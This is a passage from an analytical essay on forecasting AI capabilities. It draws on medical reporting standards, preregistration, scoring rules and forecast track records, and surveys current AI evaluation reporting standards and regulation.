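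In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21*, Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020) show that a curve can fit trial data well and still predict long-term outcomes badly. They simulated a trial with three years of follow-up, fitted several curves and extended them to 40 years. Because they had created the data, they knew the true long-term outcomes. The two curves with the best AIC gave the worst long-term predictions. The Weibull curve had the worst AIC and gave the best predictions, though these were still far from correct.

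The sickest patients had died by the end of the trial, so all the fitted hazards were falling at that point and kept falling in the extrapolation. The true hazard began to rise after about 12 years, as the survivors aged. The fitted curves eventually implied that cancer patients had a lower risk of death than healthy people of the same age. This is obvious when the hazard is plotted beside the general population's death rate but hard to see on a survival plot, so Rutherford and colleagues recommend always publishing both plots.

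They also recommend building the population's death rates into the model. In the simulated trial, this brought a flexible curve close to the truth. Using the wrong death rates, those for Finnish women in 2000, made the prediction somewhat worse, but it was still better than the prediction made without any. In another simulated trial, extending follow-up from three years to five improved the prediction of a model that included population death rates but worsened that of a model without them. More data may not fix the predictions of a curve that leaves out something important about the future.

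No method was accurate in all 32 simulated situations. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that analysts should present models covering a range of plausible assumptions. They also warn that people who judge an extrapolation's plausibility after seeing it may be biased. One alternative is to ask experts beforehand what they expect. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has since set out how to obtain and report such judgements.

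Forecasters of AI capability could adopt the hazard plot now. For a time-horizon curve, they would plot the doubling time it implies at each future date. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, the first doubling takes four months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, so the twentieth takes 16 days and the fortieth takes two days. Readers may or may not find such short doubling times plausible, but the usual chart makes them hard to notice.

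### Whether guidelines change practice

Guidelines are useful only if researchers follow them. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012), cited by Hopewell and colleagues, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 items, but only five of those differences were statistically significant. The largest concerned whether researchers had concealed the next patient's treatment group from the staff enrolling patients. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials reported this adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

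This is encouraging, but endorsing journals may also have stricter editors and attract more careful researchers. Hopewell and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot prove CONSORT caused the difference. Even if it did, more than half the trials in endorsing journals did not adequately report this basic safeguard against bias.

The COMPare project (Goldacre et al., 2019) tested more directly whether journals enforce CONSORT. It checked every trial published over about six weeks in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and compared the reported outcomes with the prespecified ones. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes.

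The journals published only 23 of COMPare's 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some editors and researchers disputed the project's judgements, and an unreported secondary outcome is often harmless. Still, the project is strong evidence that a journal can endorse a standard without checking whether its authors comply. COMPare could find the discrepancies only because the trial researchers had put their plans on record.

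Researchers enter a trial's main outcome in a public register before the trial begins, so that they cannot quietly change it later. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, and none of the earlier ones had.

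Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, because the 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates, 39% to 73% and 2% to 25%, do not overlap. About half the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which researchers without a registered plan might have presented as the main result.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides registration. Patients in the comparison groups were probably getting better care by then, which would have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Registration plausibly caused part of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

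The record for survival extrapolation is also mixed. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of NICE appraisals from 2011 to 2017, after Latimer's recommendations came out, in which only a minority used outside information such as population death rates or registry data in the extrapolation. Using such information was the part of Latimer's advice that mattered most for long-range predictions, and it is harder than running a fit statistic, which most software produces automatically.

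A researcher can also complete a checklist without making the study any better. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* says that compliance with GATHER does not indicate that the estimates are good. A developer could truthfully disclose that it fitted a straight line to four models after removing two outliers. The forecast would still be poor, but readers could see why from the disclosure.

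### Differences between drugs and AI models

A trial may have hundreds or thousands of patients, while a chart of frontier models may have eight points. With so few points, the plots and fit statistics that Latimer recommends can rarely distinguish one curve from another. Outside evidence therefore matters more for AI, but there is less of it. Nobody has a table of how fast AI abilities normally grow that is comparable to statisticians' tables of death rates by age. Full disclosure is easier, though, because a developer could print all eight scores and their error bars in one small table, without the privacy protections that medical researchers need before sharing individual patients' results.

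Much of CONSORT concerns randomisation and has no counterpart in a capability forecast. Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the treatment, because chance should balance everything else. Successive AI models differ in size, training data, methods and tools, and there is no control group. A curve can show that newer models score higher, but not which change was responsible or whether that change will continue. TRIPOD+AI, EPIFORGE and GATHER are therefore better templates, though CONSORT's flow diagram is worth copying.

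Commercial secrecy is a problem in both fields. NICE's independent assessors often lack individual patient records, and Latimer describes how they reconstruct them by scanning published survival curves, much as Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed the Chinchilla runs from a chart. But NICE can refuse to recommend a drug if the manufacturer's evidence is inadequate, and a journal can reject a paper. A developer that publishes its own system card doesn't need an editor's approval. AI researchers have begun to write reporting checklists, but these will have the same weakness unless someone can penalize those who ignore them.

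Some details of dangerous-capability tests should also stay private because they could help an attacker. EPIFORGE offers a reasonable compromise, in which forecasters who cannot release their data or code explain why, so that readers at least know what is missing.

The greatest practical difference is speed. The CONSORT team decided in January 2020 to revise its standard and published the revision in April 2025. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it doubles about 16 times in that period. COMPare's median delay of 99 days for a published letter would also be too long, since Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6. An AI standard would need frequent revision, and outsiders would need to check a forecast within days or weeks for the result to affect a release.

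The speed of AI development also makes forecasts quicker to check. A survival curve extended to 40 years may take decades to check, and by then doctors will have moved on to other drugs. Forecasters can compare a capability forecast with its first new data point within months, so if they record their predictions in advance, they can soon find out how accurate they are.

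## Registering analyses in advance and scoring forecasts

A forecaster who publishes a prediction before the result exists can't adjust it afterwards. This stops cheating, and it matters just as much for honest analysts, who can mistake random scatter for a pattern even when they run only one analysis.

### How honest choices create a pattern

An analyst is estimating how fast time horizons are growing. The newest model scores very high, so the trend seems to have changed in 2024, and the analyst fits only the models released since then. This is reasonable because the first reasoning models came out that year. If the newest model had scored low, the analyst would have seen no sign of a change and fitted the whole series, which is also reasonable because a longer series gives a steadier line. The analyst runs only one fit in either case, but always gets the faster of the two trends.

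Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible analyses. It biases the result whenever the choice depends on the data. If k analyses each estimate the growth rate with a typical error of σ, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the fastest estimate is too high on average by

σ × √(1 − r) × m

Here m is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.63 for twelve. Three starting years, two sets of tasks and two success curves already make twelve analyses. If each analysis has an error of 20% and the correlation between them is 0.5, the fastest of the twelve overstates growth by about 23%. If the true doubling time is six months, a threshold four doublings away then seems 19.5 months away instead of 24.

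### When many teams analyse the same data

Researchers in other fields have measured how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data and question. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, used football players' disciplinary records. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, used brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis*, used international surveys.

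| Study | Teams | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | 29 | Do referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 20 teams found a significant effect and 9 did not; odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93 |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 | Are nine hypotheses about brain activity correct? | On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (the most possible is 50%) |
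| Breznau and colleagues | 73 | Does immigration reduce public support for social policies? | About 25% of the fitted models showed a significant reduction, 17% a significant increase and 58% neither |

In the red-card study, the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their methods each explained little of the spread in results. Still, the median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning 31% higher odds of a red card, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

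Many of the brain-imaging teams produced similar maps of brain activity and disagreed only after deciding how strong a signal had to be to count. Capability forecasters who agree on the curve can also disagree if they choose different scores to represent a dangerous level of skill.

Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, and these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the results. Critics replied that nearly all the estimated effects were small, so the teams disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its statistical significance. That is fair, but a safety decision often depends on whether a result crosses a threshold.

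One team's confidence interval includes none of this spread. The teams also had little to gain from any particular answer, whereas a developer's release date may depend on what its analysts find.

### Fixing the analysis before the results

Preregistration removes the freedom to choose after seeing the data. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers write down the question, the data they will use, their rules for excluding results, the calculation, and what each possible result would mean.
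2. They place a dated copy in a public archive where they cannot alter it.
3. They collect the data and carry out the plan.
4. They report every planned result, and label any other analysis as exploratory.

Medical trial registries record planned analyses before the results are known. With capability curves, however, the scores of past models are already public, so an analyst who has seen them can register whichever analysis gives a striking result. Forecasters therefore have to register predictions about models nobody has tested yet.

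A registered report goes further by having a journal's reviewers criticise the question and methods before the researchers have any data, while the plan can still change. The journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Once the results are in, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions are justified. This protects against researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the data, and it stops journals from rejecting studies because the results are disappointing.

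*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may come from the choice of topics, since researchers may use registered reports to test ideas they doubt, and many of these reports repeated earlier studies. But even among the registered reports on new questions, only about half had a positive result. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so selective analysis and publication probably explain much of the difference.

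The most common objection to preregistration is that plans are vague or that researchers ignore them. A plan to "fit a suitable growth curve" rules out almost nothing. In *Comparing Dream to Reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered psychology studies against their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely, and only one of the other 25 disclosed all its departures. Registration still made these departures possible to find. Forms with a separate field for each decision help make plans less vague, and for a forecast the surest remedy is to register the code that will produce the number.

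Another objection is that a plan can commit researchers to a bad analysis. If a test's answers turn out to have leaked, researchers should drop the test even if they had planned to use it. They can change the plan as long as they say so and, where possible, report the original analysis beside the new one.

### Running every defensible analysis

When the data are already public, analysts can run all the reasonable analyses instead of choosing one. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues named this a multiverse analysis in 2016. The analyst lists every choice and the defensible options for each, discards combinations that make no sense, and runs the rest. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed the specification curve to display the results. It shows them from lowest to highest, with the options that produced each result marked below it.

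In January 2026, METR gave doubling times for two sets of tasks and three starting years, which together form a small multiverse analysis. From shortest to longest, they are 89, 109, 131, 165, 196 and 196 days. Changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 shortens the average doubling time by 97 days, while changing the set of tasks shortens it by 18. Arguments about METR's trend should therefore focus on which years to include.

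An analyst can also use a specification curve to test whether a pattern is more than chance. To test for an acceleration, the analyst simulates many sets of scores that follow one steady trend with realistic scatter, and runs every analysis on each set. If the simulated curves often show as much acceleration as the real curve, the real curve is weak evidence of an acceleration.

Critics say the set of analyses is arbitrary. If METR had listed the 2024 start twice, as January and July, and both had given the same doubling times, the median of the list would have fallen from 148 days to 120 with no new evidence. So the share of analyses that give an answer is not the probability that the answer is true. The range and the choices that produce it are more informative than the median, though the range also depends on which options the analyst includes.

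A multiverse also gives poor analyses the same weight as good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that it should include only equally justified analyses, because inferior ones can hide a real effect. Forecasters can partly address this by testing each analysis on held-out data and dropping those that predict badly. Nguyen and Fithian compared methods of estimating time horizons in this way. But held-out tests can't always show which analysis is better, as with the four growth curves that fitted METR's data equally well. Registering the list of analyses before the next model appears at least stops anyone from tailoring the list to that model's results.

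### Scoring rules

A registered forecast also needs a method of scoring. For a yes-or-no event, a common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

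This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

An interval forecast has two qualities. Coverage is how often the outcomes fall inside the intervals, and 80% intervals should contain about 80% of them. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster could give an interval of a thousand years four times out of five and an absurd one the fifth time. The interval score combines the two qualities:

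score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the interval

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside the interval, and the last term is zero when the outcome falls inside it. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each month by which the outcome misses the interval adds a 10-point penalty. The table shows the scores for two 80% forecasts of when models will cross a threshold.

| Actual crossing | Forecast of 10 to 20 months | Forecast of 2 to 60 months |
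|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 10 | 58 |
| 24 months | 50 | 58 |
| 30 months | 110 | 58 |

The narrow forecast scores better even when it misses by four months, but much worse when it misses by ten.

### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of how AI agents would score on three tests in January 2026. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real projects, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches an expert's.

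Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* adds forecasts from smaller groups, with 12 people for SWE-bench Verified and 8 for Cybench.

| Test | Best score, end of 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey | Metaculus | Best score, end of 2025 |
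|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, all three forecasts were six to eight points too high. The simplest possible baseline, which assumes no progress, would have been nine points too low, so the forecasts were only slightly more accurate. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI 2027 scenario's forecast was also too high, at 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

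The Cybench forecasts were 12 to 20 points too low, but assuming no progress would have missed by 47 points. Pimpale and colleagues had suspected that people had put little effort into getting good results on Cybench, and the outcome fits that explanation. Epoch AI suggests that the survey also erred because some forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. For safety, underestimating hacking ability is more worrying than overestimating it.

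The RE-Bench comparison is less fair to Pimpale and colleagues. Their forecast of 0.73 assumed weak elicitation, and they warned that it might be too low. The 1.13 is the best reported score and covers only five of the seven problems. These outcomes also don't test their low-elicitation forecasts for the other two tests, because a fair check would require running the newest models with the same simple tools.

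Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on older models before choosing one. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a single score summarising several benchmarks, then used that score to predict the result on the target test. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points. They chose the second-best method, which was based on users' ratings, because ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. Its typical error was 9.5 points on the older models, and its errors in the real forecasts were 6 and 16 points.

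That backtest was a weak guide to the real task. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts extended nearly a year ahead. It also used general tests of knowledge and reasoning rather than tests of agents.

Their date forecasts show why coverage is not enough. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed 1 by the end of 2025, at least a year before the central date. An interval this wide could easily include that result and still be of little use for planning.

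### Forecasts of official risk levels

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025, which is closer to what safety planners need to know.

| Risk | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
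| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | – |

The average score on the first three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the level could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with basic training, and it rose for that reason. Three questions are too few to rank the forecasters, but the contrast with the benchmark results suggests that predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting when a company will decide that a risk has grown.

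Nobody can score the persuasion forecast. A registration should therefore state what happens if the measure disappears or changes.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. As *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. The forecast's 60% interval ran from about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to about 40 (the 80th).

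On 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

The forecast covers the whole year, so the final result isn't in yet. Press accounts of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put the best models at about one working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess is now too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The March revision, which Cotra made in response to one very noisy measurement, would then be further off than the forecast it replaced. The November figure is rough too, and models that METR has not yet tested may do better.

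Simple rivals help to judge a forecast like this. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and extending the three trends that METR published in January gives these horizons a year after that model's release:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 91 hours |

The trend since 2023 comes closest to a working week. An analyst who announced in December that this had always been the right trend would be choosing it after seeing the result and leaving out the two trends that did worse. If METR or anyone else names one of the three now, readers can test it against next year's scores.

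Cotra's forecast also shows that a measure can change after a prediction is made. METR replaced its set of tasks two weeks after the January forecast and changed them again in November. It also warns that it may measure a model long after its release, or not at all. A forecast of the longest published horizon therefore depends partly on which models METR has time to test. A careful registration would name the version of the tasks and the date by which results must be published.

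### Registered scaling predictions

The most precise success so far is a preregistered forecast of training loss for Delphi, the Marin Project's open suite of models. The forecast was based on the smaller models and came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, according to Marin Community's description of one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Held and the Marin Community (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

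*Meta Models* (2026) checked the team's forecasts on all seven large Delphi runs. The average error was 0.018 nats, the usual unit of loss. A standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A newer statistical method reduced the average error to 0.009, but its designers already had access to the results, so only the Marin forecast was made in advance.

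A single precise forecast is strong evidence if it succeeds. Suppose a worthless method's error were equally likely to be anywhere within 0.15 nats in either direction. For a loss of about 2.25, the method would come within 0.2% (0.0045 nats) only 3% of the time.

Marin has since registered a second forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. That is good news for the developers, but it is still a forecasting error. A safety team would make the same kind of error if it underestimated a dangerous ability. Without an interval, readers can't tell whether an error was larger than the forecasters expected.

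The Marin team also forecast scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Small models score close to chance on these tests, so the team first used compute to predict a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The team then converted that measure into accuracy with an S-curve derived from a separate group of models.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated this procedure for a set of school mathematics problems, fitting to the smallest Delphi models and predicting the larger ones. The S-curve fitted well. But the first step, which looked reliable over a shorter range, became inaccurate as more of the larger models were held out, so the accuracy forecasts were poor. Predicting overall loss well therefore does not guarantee good forecasts of a particular skill, even for models that share one recipe.

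### Forecasting rare harmful behaviour

Developers also need to forecast what an existing model will do when far more people use it. A tester may try a thousand requests before release, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for using a small test to estimate the risk at that larger scale.

They start by measuring, for each test request, the probability that the model will give a harmful answer. This probability can be far too small for the answer to appear in the test, but the researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They then take the ten riskiest requests and fit a line that shows how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of requests, n. In the simplest form of their formula,

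−log p = A × n^(−c)

Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks −log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75.

| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of risk scores. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

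In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer needs a large safety margin. Some settings had better results. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. On multiple-choice tests of whether models would choose actions such as seeking power, the average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for simpler methods.

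Jones and colleagues made these predictions on held-out requests instead of registering them before a release. They also assumed that users' requests would resemble the test requests. Real attackers change tactics when an attempt fails, so they may find weaknesses using requests unlike any of the test requests. The fit depends on only ten requests, and the researchers acknowledge that a different sample can change the forecast.

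### How many outcomes it takes

Jones and colleagues could compare thousands of predictions with results, while a forecaster of frontier models may get three or four outcomes a year. The table shows the chance that every outcome falls inside the forecaster's 80% intervals, both when those intervals are accurate and when the forecaster is overconfident and they contain the outcome only half the time.

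| Outcomes | All inside, accurate forecaster | All inside, overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |

Three successes out of three therefore multiply the odds that the forecaster is accurate rather than overconfident by about four. That is useful evidence but far from conclusive, and smaller differences take many more forecasts to detect. A checker needs about 140 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that "80%" intervals really cover only 70% of outcomes.

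Forecasts of AI progress are rarely independent. One unexpectedly strong model can set records on hacking, coding and research tests in the same week, so missed forecasts on all three may have a single cause. Forecasters also share assumptions, which is probably why the survey, Metaculus, and Pimpale and colleagues all erred in the same direction on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench.

Forecasters can collect evidence faster by registering a prediction for every new model on every test, including models they expect to be ordinary. They should also register forecasts for three, six and twelve months ahead, because accuracy at three months is weak evidence of accuracy at twelve. If they made 20 independent forecasts a year, they would need seven years to reach 140. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would double 21 times before the check was complete.

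## What AI reporting standards ask for now

An outsider who wants to check a scaling forecast needs the scores behind it, the method used to fit a curve to them, and a dated prediction to compare with later results. Researchers, companies and governments have written reporting rules for AI in the past few years, but each set covers only some of these items.

### STREAM

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, introduced in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to model reports (also called system cards), which developers publish with new models. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological skill. Developers can fill in a three-page template, and outsiders can grade a finished report against the same criteria.

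| Part of STREAM | What developers report, among other things |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, and any score that would confirm or rule out the ability |
| Test construction | The number of questions and how the developer graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompting and tools |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
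| Baseline | How well people did on the test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, predictions about near-term performance, and notable disagreements |

Several of these items would help someone check a forecast. A reader can calculate a margin of error from the number of questions, even if the developer gives none. Comparing the current model's score with the score that would confirm the ability shows how far the model is from the threshold. Developers also state whether they preregistered the conditions that would prove their conclusion wrong.

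STREAM's request for near-term predictions comes closest to a scaling forecast, but STREAM has no item on how the developer made them. A developer could write that its next model will probably score above 60% without naming the earlier models or the curve behind that prediction. Readers could later check whether the prediction was right, but they couldn't tell whether the method was trustworthy.

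Readers can build the curve themselves from a series of STREAM reports only if the test stays the same. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a benchmark on laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but it made earlier and later scores hard to compare, because a model that guesses can score 25% on four-option questions but almost nothing on open-ended ones. Under STREAM, OpenAI would have to describe the new format but would not have to retest older models on it.

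McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM, like the medical guidelines, measures the quality of reporting, so a poor test can still earn full marks. Because some details could help an attacker, developers can withhold them from the public, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and print that body's statement in the report.

### A checklist for scaling laws

Li and colleagues proposed a checklist specifically for scaling curves after finding that the 51 papers they surveyed left out a lot of information.

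| What the paper provides | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of how the researchers trained the models | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| A description of how they evaluated the models | 29 |
| A description of how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most papers give the fitted law, but only a third include the data needed to refit it. Fifteen papers do not explain how the researchers counted computing power or parameters, although this choice can change the fitted law considerably.

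The checklist has four parts, in which researchers describe the formula and the reasons for it, the models they trained, the data they collected from those models, and the fitting procedure, including the optimiser and its starting values. They also say how much of their data they used and how they validated the law. These items cover most of the choices that changed the results in the refits by Li and colleagues, and a forecaster of dangerous capabilities could adopt them almost unchanged.

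The short form has no item for error bars, though. It also sets no limit on extrapolation, because researchers do not agree on how far a scaling law can be trusted beyond its data. Most of the surveyed papers trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters. A researcher could complete every item and still extend the curve to models a thousand times larger.

Li and colleagues also had in mind researchers who train their own models. An outsider who plots several companies' models by release date would have to leave much of the training section blank. Readers could still learn from the blanks how many conditions had changed from one point to the next.

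### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how AI evaluations are reported and finds three recurring complaints: readers could not reproduce the results, could not find or understand them, and had no good way to hold developers to account. It proposes a short card for each model that lists every test with its measure, score and prompting method, followed by safety results and outside risk assessments.

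The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, shows both the value and the limits of the format. Its empty fields for safety tests and outside assessments reveal omissions that readers might miss in a long report. But the card also lists a score of 25.0% on AIME-24, a 30-question mathematics competition. That equals 7.5 correct answers, so the score is presumably an average over several attempts. The card has no field for the number of attempts or for the margin of error, which could be as large as 15 percentage points.

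Each card describes one model, so readers would have to compare many cards to find a trend, and without error bars they couldn't tell a trend from scatter. Dhar and colleagues do add a way to challenge claims, which is useful for forecasts. Developers would link each card to a complaint form, name the team responsible, and publish deadlines for replying. An outsider who found a mistake in a forecast could then get a correction while it still mattered.

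### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests by who should see it.

- **The public** sees the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also see the full threat models, the detailed methods and analysis, and the elicitation.
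- **The developer**, and sometimes a government agency, keeps the specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets.

There are good reasons to keep a recipe for misuse out of a public report, but withholding elicitation details also hides one of the main causes of error in a capability curve. A reader who saw only Meta's original hacking scores, for instance, would have had no reason to suspect that better elicitation would raise them so much. The Forum notes that many experts wanted elicitation details to be public, but there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, it suggests developers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

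The tiers can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish only its overall risk level and keep most details private. Suppose a developer's first three models score 10, 20 and 40% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and the fourth scores 75%. The public chart could end at 40%, and readers would not see the score that showed whether progress was speeding up.

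Some experts quoted by the Forum want more openness when a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This openness also seems right for forecasts, because a low score gives an attacker little help and can result from weak elicitation.

### Official texts

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security rules for the models that pose the greatest risks.

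The code contains the clearest official requirement to forecast capabilities. Signatories define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. They then estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify each estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The code allows, but does not require, estimates in the form of "time ranges or probability distributions".

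Signatories put these estimates in their safety framework and give the EU's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework. They date and number every update and explain what they changed, so the AI Office could score old forecasts against later events. They reassess the framework at least every 12 months, which is slow at the current pace of progress, and sooner if they have grounds to think it is no longer adequate.

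The code also lists forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power, as a way to gather evidence about a risk. But the requirement to justify an estimate does not explicitly include supplying the scores, the fitted curve or the results of other plausible fits. The unredacted version goes to the AI Office, so outside researchers may see only a summary.

According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of companies that signed the Code of Practice has discussed combining their forecasts into an industry-wide view. This could encourage companies to be candid, because no single company's plans would be visible, but it would also prevent outsiders from seeing which companies forecast well. Averaging would not remove errors that the companies share, such as a belief that the recent pace will continue.

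The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must also publish a report on each model's capabilities and risk assessments, and submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 makes more documents public than the EU code does, but it does not require developers to forecast when a model will cross a threshold.

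NIST's guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation is voluntary. A developer who followed its report on statistical models would say which set of questions each error bar applies to, making each point on a curve easier to interpret. The guidance covers the analysis of benchmark results but doesn't tell forecasters how to extend a trend.

### How well published reports support their claims

Critics have found that even long, detailed reports can fail to explain how test results support their conclusions. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman examined 2025 reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the companies rarely explain why a given score means a model is safe.

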